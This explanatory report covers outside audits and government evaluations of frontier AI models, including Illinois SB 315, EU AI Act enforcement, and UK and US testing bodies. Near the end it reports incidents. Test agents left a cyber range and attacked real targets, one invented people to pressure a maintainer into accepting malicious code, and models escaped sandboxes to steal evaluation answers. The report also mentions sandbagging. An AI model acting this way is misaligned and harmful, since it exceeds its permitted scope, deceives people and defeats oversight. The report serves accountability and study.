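A fully independent evaluator needs neither money nor permission from the developer. The Michigan researchers who checked Epic's sepsis model came close, because their own health system held both the model's scores and the patients' records. Hardly anyone can do the same with an unreleased frontier model, since only the developer can grant access.

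For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the testing organisation METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Secure AI Now, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require such assessments, says in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't judge redactions themselves. But participation was voluntary, so any of the companies could refuse next time.

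An evaluator described as a "third party" isn't necessarily independent of the developer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys a system, which could include another department of the same company.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor may check whether the company followed its own rules. For example, to examine OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, an evaluator would give the model software to break into, as Irregular did. An auditor would read the internal report on the release and check whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen Irregular's results before making its recommendation.

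As with evaluations of performance and of process, a good finding from one is weak evidence about the other.

Inconsistent use of the word "audit" adds to the confusion. Kim and colleagues reserve it for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for work that also covers how the company built the system and is meant to help the company improve. In Illinois law, "audit" means a check on the company's rules and controls. A customer who hears that a developer has "passed an audit" should find out which of these the auditor examined.

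### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has promised in a published framework to test every major version of its models for the ability to help with biological weapons before staff use that version widely. It hires an auditor to check whether it kept the promise last year.

Independent evaluators and auditors first agree on which models, period and promises they will check. If that scope is narrow, a clean opinion may cover very little. For example, an audit that covered only released models would miss any versions that staff had used for months before release.

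The company and the auditor also have to decide what makes a version "major", how many users make its use "wide", and what counts as a test. If they wait until the auditor has found an untested version, the company can argue that the version was a minor one.

The auditor also needs access to test results, training records and the people who made the decisions. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving it none, because auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can explain in five minutes why two dates in a log don't match, while the auditor might never work it out from the files.

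The tests usually cover only a sample. Say the company's log lists 40 major versions, the auditor checks 10 at random, and all 10 have a test report with the right date. If the company had in fact failed to test 4 of the 40, the auditor would miss the problem whenever all 4 were among the versions it didn't check:

- Chance of missing all 4 with a sample of 10: (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30
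- Chance of missing all 4 with a sample of 20: (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.05

So an auditor who finds no failures in 10 versions could still be missing many in the rest. Neither sample would include versions that the company left out of the log. The auditor can find those only by comparing the log with another source, such as records of computing use.

The auditor then gives an opinion. Kim and colleagues borrow its four grades from financial auditing. The lowest is "inadequate access", for cases where the auditor couldn't do the audit. The other three are failing to meet basic expectations, meeting them without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice. Including "inadequate access" is a good idea, because an auditor who can't refuse to give an opinion will be tempted to give a vague one.

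Finally, someone outside the company has to receive the report. If only the company's executives read it, the audit may improve its work, but it can't reassure customers or alert a regulator.

### How access limits the conclusion

Charnock and colleagues describe three types of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect all the internals and train the model further.

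Even black-box access can vary a great deal. Astra refused or avoided some of the questions in OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, so an outsider with the ordinary version couldn't tell whether its real score was above or below the threshold. An outsider with a version that doesn't refuse could ask those questions again.

An outside evaluator with any kind of access can prove that a model can do something dangerous, since one working exploit is enough. Showing that a model can't is much harder, because a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator wrote poor prompts, or that the model held back. More access helps rule out the last two explanations. With white-box access, for example, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few similar tasks and see whether the ability appears.

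Evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. Information about the training data can show whether it included the test questions, and the company's own results show which areas to test more closely. Evaluators need time to build tests, fix mistakes in them and run them again. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

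Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it in three levels. They match these to terms in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "best practice" |
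| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

This matching is the researchers' reading, and the AI Office may disagree. If the office accepts their reading, a developer could give evaluators little more than a chat window and still call that access "best practice".

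Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator can use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out its size and parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Those methods take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

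### Illinois's SB 315

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which rely on what developers publish about themselves.

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers. The act uses SB 53's thresholds to define these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it and report safety incidents, but doesn't need an auditor.

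A large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section, like SB 53, requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, give the state a summary of the risks of internal use, and avoid materially false statements.

The compulsory audit doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours or the whistleblower protections, because these are in other sections.

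#### Independence and access

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The act doesn't define "financial interest", and it doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services or limit how long an auditor can keep the same client.

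The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff, which Chiodo considers most important, or the right to query a model. An auditor might argue that both are necessary, but a developer could reply that neither is a "material".

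#### What the auditor certifies and who can read it

The auditor's report must explain whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

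These audits do not certify that a model is safe. If a developer's framework sets a very high threshold for danger and its models stay below it, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit duty as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That fairly describes how the state will learn about the company's conduct, but the company still writes most of the rules that the auditor will check.

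Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. As under SB 53, it can redact sensitive passages but must generally explain what it removed and why. The state's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads it in full.

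Audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois act starts requiring a framework on the same day, so the first auditors will have little history of compliance with the act to examine, although most of the companies should by then have had two years of practice under California's law. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. These penalties don't apply to auditors who do careless work.

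### External evaluators under the EU's Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice calls for independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security.

A developer that has signed the Code can go without independent evaluators in two cases. In the first, the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks the developer already understands well. This spares a company from repeating the whole evaluation for a small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and is most likely to get it wrong when it hasn't noticed a model's new abilities. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning when it reads the Model Report, which is usually after the developer has decided to release the model.

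The second exemption is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some exemption like this seems unavoidable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the developer judge whether the available candidates are qualified.

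The Code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The AI Act separately lets the Commission appoint its own experts.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls over their frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent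 board committee to receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

This structure is sensible, and large companies already use a similar one for their finances. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them, with SpaceX now in xAI's place:

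- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably apply. That could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but they would later be judging their own advice.

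The deadlines leave out most of what makes an audit informative: a date by which the auditors must finish, a test of independence, a minimum level of access and a duty to publish. The auditor's task is also uncertain. Mascellino describes it as assessing the company's controls, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds more like testing the models. A company could therefore seem to keep the promise by hiring either an accounting firm or a team of hackers.

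| | SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Whether the developer followed its framework and related duties | What the model can do | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who must take part | Large frontier developers, by law | Companies that sign | Nobody; six companies volunteered |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | The AI Office, in the Model Report | A committee of the company's board |
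| Timing | Yearly from January 2028 | Before release, and again afterwards | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |

In all three, the developer chooses the outside evaluator or auditor. SB 315 lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if the federal rules require audits that are at least roughly as strict. The voluntary accord seems unlikely to qualify.

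### What happened in New York

Audits of frontier developers are too new to have much of a track record, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to make companies commission and publish such audits for commercial products.

For *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black searched for audit results and asked lawyers and auditors for tips, but had found results from only five companies by mid-September 2023. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators later examined 391 employers and found audits from 18, or about 5%.

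This doesn't show that the other 95% broke the law. *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a slide deck from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached another way. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as a cover letter can decide that its tool isn't covered, and doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't know whether the employer broke the law, used a tool in an exempt way or used no tool at all. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

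The city agency also had trouble telling these cases apart. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one. DLA Piper adds that the comptroller criticised how the agency handled complaints. Relying on complaints was likely to work badly, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements.

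The published audits have gaps, partly because their ratios exclude the many applicants who don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants known to belong to group A and 50 of 200 known to belong to group B. The impact ratio is 25% ÷ 30% = 0.83, above the usual threshold of 0.80. The tool also selects 10 of another 100 applicants whose group is unknown. If they all belong to group B, that group's selection rate is 60 ÷ 300 = 20% and the ratio falls to 0.67, a disparity that an auditor could miss even when following the city's method correctly.

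Illinois has avoided part of New York's problem. Revenue and training compute are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relies on a score, although only the company may know its training compute. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of the companies that file. Journalists and competitors can then notice which companies are missing, which nobody could do with New York's employers.

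### Trying out a third-party process

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a more thorough process could work in practice. Their process includes an interview guide for everyone from executives to the people affected, a chart of who is responsible for what, and a template for the final report. Its main component is a rubric for grading each stage of a project, from the original idea to monitoring, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The rubric has separate grades for how the team worked and for the results.

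The researchers tried it on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, for which they interviewed four employees. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, for which they spoke to seven people, including three who would use the tool.

The interviews revealed problems that a benchmark would have missed. The document tool existed largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to it in testing, and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the system would affect people but could not get concrete information.

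The timing of the reviews also mattered, because staff on both projects had changed. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and some interviewees struggled to remember early decisions or hadn't been there for them. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one review, it may get the most from an early one, before it has spent much on the system. Frontier audits under SB 315 will instead happen every year, whatever stage a model has reached.

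The study is modest evidence that the process works. The researchers applied their own method and didn't collect the data, performance figures or documents that the process calls for, so they tested the interviews much more than the checks on results. They interviewed none of the people seeking housing. They can't show that either organisation improved, and one of the systems had already been shut down. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, was among the sponsors of the research.

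Six experts in AI auditing and governance also reviewed the process and mostly found it sound and easy to learn. But one, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Two others shared the concern about incentives. The sample is tiny, but the concern fits what happened in New York, where few employers published even when the law required it.

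### The objections and the proposed remedies

Critics most often object that nobody has agreed on what a good AI audit is. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where the profession spent decades working out what it means. AI has nothing comparable yet, though some groups have started to develop standards. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system. The rubric from Kim and colleagues is another attempt, though one of their experts thought it too general and another found it less suited to general-purpose AI. Standards like these can make audits more consistent, but they don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Under SB 315, a developer decides this in its own framework.

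The second common complaint is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. SB 315 bans the crudest forms of dependence, such as a fee that rises with a good result, but an auditor who reports too many problems can still lose the client. A state could go further by choosing the auditors itself and billing the developers. Illinois already has part of what this would require, because SB 315 makes large frontier developers pay the state's costs of administering the act. But the state would also need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and it would have to compete with developers and auditing firms to hire them.

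Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different remedy in September 2026. Krywko reports that he wants outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This would solve much of the access problem, including access to people, but it might also make the evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo expects that auditors who work and socialise with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them.

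Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, since a public report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would do harm. A better test is whether someone other than the company can check the redactions. METR's statement about what the four companies had removed is a step towards this, and SB 315 could have gone further by giving the attorney general the full report.

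Other critics worry that audits will become checklist exercises. SB 315 lists ten topics that a framework must address, and an auditor could confirm that all ten are there without learning whether the developer's tests are any good. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use processes like theirs for "performative compliance", and suggest that publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on companies to improve. Publication would help most if the reports included test results as well as procedures, but the auditor would then need people who can run and judge the tests. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. Very few organisations could assemble such a team for one frontier developer, let alone six.

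These problems all add to the concern about audit-washing that commenters raised with the NTIA. A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads customers and regulators to stop asking questions. SB 315 offers some protection by requiring auditors to disclose their methods and the information they reviewed, so a reader can see, for example, that an auditor read only policies and never spoke to an engineer. The six companies that signed the White House accord haven't promised this disclosure, so if one of them announces next year that its auditor found its controls working, outsiders may have no way of knowing what the auditor examined.

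## How and why regulators evaluate models themselves

The outside evaluators described so far mostly see what a developer agrees to show them, and the developer usually chooses them. A regulator with the right legal powers can pick its own testers and order the developer to give them access.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, and require changes or impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office does this work. The best-known government testers elsewhere, in the UK and the US, can't force a company to take part.

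### Two reasons to evaluate

Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two reasons. The Office can assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has requested isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, but only in models that the Act classes as posing them.

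The AI Office doesn't have to suspect a breach before it investigates a risk, because a provider can do everything the Act requires and still release a dangerous model. A risk investigation is about what the model can do, while a compliance check is mainly about the company's conduct.

Outside experts can prompt an investigation. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts in June. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that if a simple majority of members agrees, the panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model, which allows the office to request information or start an evaluation. The office can also act without an alert.

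### From a question to a finding

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 63% on a biology test with a threshold of 80%, but doesn't say how many questions the model refused. On a similar test, refusals determined whether GPT-6 Astra's score was above or below the threshold, so the AI Office wants to know where the new model falls.

The office would normally start by asking the developer for documents, such as the model's answer to every question. If the developer sends them all, the office can recalculate the score itself and probably has no grounds for a compliance evaluation.

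If the answers are missing or unclear, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue can quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it also warns a developer that has something to hide.

The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates the model. The Commission then requests access in a formal decision that states the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which have been in force since August 10, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The decision must specify which parts of the model the developer has to open up and by what technical means, and it can also set a minimum connection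 speed.

Speed matters because modern tests involve long tasks and many attempts. For example, an evaluator might give a model 500 tasks, let it try each one ten times, and allow half an hour per attempt:

- Total running time: 500 × 10 × 0.5 = 2,500 hours
- One attempt at a time: 2,500 ÷ 24 ≈ 104 days
- Fifty attempts at a time: 2,500 ÷ 50 = 50 hours, or about two days

A developer that allowed only one attempt at a time would technically have given access, but the evaluation would take more than three months.

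The evaluators then run their tests. In the biology example, they would want a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation prescribes the form of their findings.

If the findings point to a breach, the Commission can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. This exchange is what Bovens calls the debate between actor and forum, which the NTIA's accountability chain leaves out. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full file. They might discover, for instance, that the evaluators had marked a correct answer as wrong. But the right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents,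 and it is unclear from the regulation whether test questions count as internal.

If the evaluation finds no breach, the public may never learn that it took place. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) asked the Commission to publish a redacted summary of every completed evaluation, but the final regulation doesn't require one. Uuk is head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

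### What the Commission can ask to see

The AI Act mentions only access through an API, the interface that software uses to send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's regulation adds access to the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and to the computers that host it. Evaluators may also be allowed to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. Their access can match or exceed that of any of the provider's employees.

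This can amount to what Charnock and colleagues, writing about outside evaluators, call white-box access. Uuk illustrates its importance with METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. White-box access helps evaluators rule out such deliberate underperformance.

Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to the model both with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't expressly guarantee this, but it bans technical constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Safeguards that make a model refuse every dangerous question seem a good example of such a constraint.

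The access the Commission requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It would have trouble justifying a demand for a model's weights to find out whether a company had kept its test records, but the same demand would be much easier to defend if it suspected the model could help with biological weapons.

#### Testing without being watched

A provider that logs every query to its model can read the Commission's test questions. It could then train the model to answer them well, or make it behave more cautiously whenever a query looks like a test. The Commission can therefore require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

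The developer's logs may be the quickest way to notice that a model is doing something dangerous, so if the Commission switches them off while testing an AI agent, it needs good monitoring of its own.

#### The Commission's experts

The Commission can use outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. An AI company that must be audited under Illinois's SB 315 picks its own auditor, but a company under evaluation in the EU can only object to the Commission's choice.

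When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Experts must declare their interests, a requirement missing from the draft that Uuk criticised. But the Commission only has to take these ties into account, so a recent contract with a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

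Uuk compares this with the European Medicines Agency, whose experts can't have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk also proposed a ban, which the regulation doesn't include, on evaluators taking jobs with AI providers for a year afterwards, since an expert who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient.

Stricter rules would leave fewer people to choose from. Even Uuk proposed letting experts move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. The field is small. METR, for example, has assessed the internal models of four large developers and also has a contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, according to Schwab and colleagues.

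### Public bodies that test but can't punish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what the most advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. It has no statutory mandate. Companies decide which models to submit, and the institute can't require them to change a model, whatever it finds.

Developers can still give evaluators deep access voluntarily. In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with some of the company's safety filters switched off. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU had needed months to get any access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share only in June. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI Office didn't yet have its legal powers then. But developers may well show more to a trusted partner than to a body that can fine them.

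The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards for the US government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI also tests companies' models by agreement and has no power to punish them. It doesn't need an agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it evaluated in 2025.

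#### Voluntary testing before release

In June 2026, a US executive order set out a scheme in which developers can volunteer their models for government testing before release. If the government finds that a model can break into widely used software, the developer can strengthen the safeguards and software makers can fix the flaws before the public gets the model. Withdrawing a model after release is harder, and a company can't take back weights it has published.

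Because the testing is voluntary, the models that most need it may not get it. A developer can decline if it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor to release. The public also can't learn anything about a company that declined from another company's good result.

The American scheme for reviewing models before release is voluntary, and the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on the market. The Next Web overstated both schemes when it described American companies as facing two governments that demand review before release.

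| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets a model | Can order access | By agreement with the developer | By agreement, or by downloading open weights |
| What it can do with a bad result | Start steps towards a fine or other measures | Tell the developer, advise the government, publish | Tell the developer, advise the government, publish |
| If the developer refuses | Can fine it for refusing | No test | No test, unless the weights are public |

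### How common binding evaluation is

The British and American arrangements are closer to the norm than the European one. In their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had at least one. But only six of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were guidance, strategies or bills that had not passed.

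The provisions mostly leave testing to the organisation that has something to lose from the results. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, thirty allow an independent third party to do the testing, and another thirty assign it to a national authority. Instruments also tend to specify a type of test without setting a pass mark. Only two provisions in the sample call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. That test would best show whether a model helps a novice make a weapon.

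Eleven of the jurisdictions have created a public body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues see this as a problem of mandate more than of technical skill, because governments have paid for testing without attaching consequences to the results.

The study counts what laws and policies contain, not what happens in practice, where soft rules can be more effective than their wording suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory. Japan also tests AI through public procurement, so a company that ignores the guidance may lose government customers.

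#### The puzzle of South Korea

The study contradicts itself on whether any country outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. According to the abstract, none does. But the section on evaluation lists two binding provisions that apply to developers: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law on AI.

The abstract seems to be right about Article 30, which doesn't appear to impose a duty to test. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version, the article's title is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Chambers' *A blueprint for AI governance* describes a minister who may support organisations that take up certification voluntarily.

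Article 32 of the same law does impose an obligation to ensure AI safety, and the study also reports that Korean AI businesses have binding duties to assess and manage risks. A developer could hardly assess an advanced model's risks without testing it. So the dispute is partly about what counts as an evaluation duty, but Article 30 is weak support for the claim that South Korea has one.

### What government testers contribute

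Government testers who can't impose penalties can still discover things, improve methods and advise decision-makers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how this can work, although the evaluation it describes went badly wrong.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, because AISI wanted to know the most the models could do.

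On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They found that an agent had gone beyond the simulation and was acting against real people and organisations. Within an hour, they had stopped the runs. A review of all 122 then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
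| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but wrote that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

The 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one continuous line of activity, and an agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.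 AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

The most important finding was unrelated to the question the evaluation was meant to answer. AISI learned of it by reading the records of what the agents did, and a table of scores for the two cyber ranges would not have shown it. An outside evaluator can read such records only if the developer or the test setup provides them.

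AISI's general security monitoring detected the problem only afterwards, so AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It will also restrict internet access and check that every task can be solved within the rules. Other evaluators can adopt these measures without first making the same mistake.

AISI had no power to make Anthropic or OpenAI change anything. Instead, it worked with both companies, warned the people affected and published its account. A finding like this can still lead to consequences in another jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries without enforcement powers could share records of serious incidents with the EU's AI Office, which does have such powers.

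AISI, the evaluator, also had to answer for its own conduct. It plans to have METR review the incident independently, though apparently nobody outside the British government could have required it to.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Earlier in July, by contrast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the models were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

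These cases make it harder to assume that testing a model is safe and that the risk begins at release. They also show how much regulators rely on companies to tell them what happens inside. After the OpenAI incident, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

#### The Commission's response

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

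In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the attacks had hit organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As far as is publicly known, the case is still at the first step of the procedure, and the Commission hasn't ordered access to either company's models over the incidents.

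#### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission may have trouble going further because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape during testing.

The problem affects the power to evaluate as well as the developer's duties. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate "general-purpose AI models", which the Act defines to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. On a broad reading of this exclusion, the office couldn't demand access to an unreleased model even after the model had carried out an attack.

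There are three ways to avoid this reading. One is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that hacks a live website is certainly acting in the real world. The companies could reply that they never intended to test there, but this would be less convincing from a developer that had given its agents open internet access, as AISI did.

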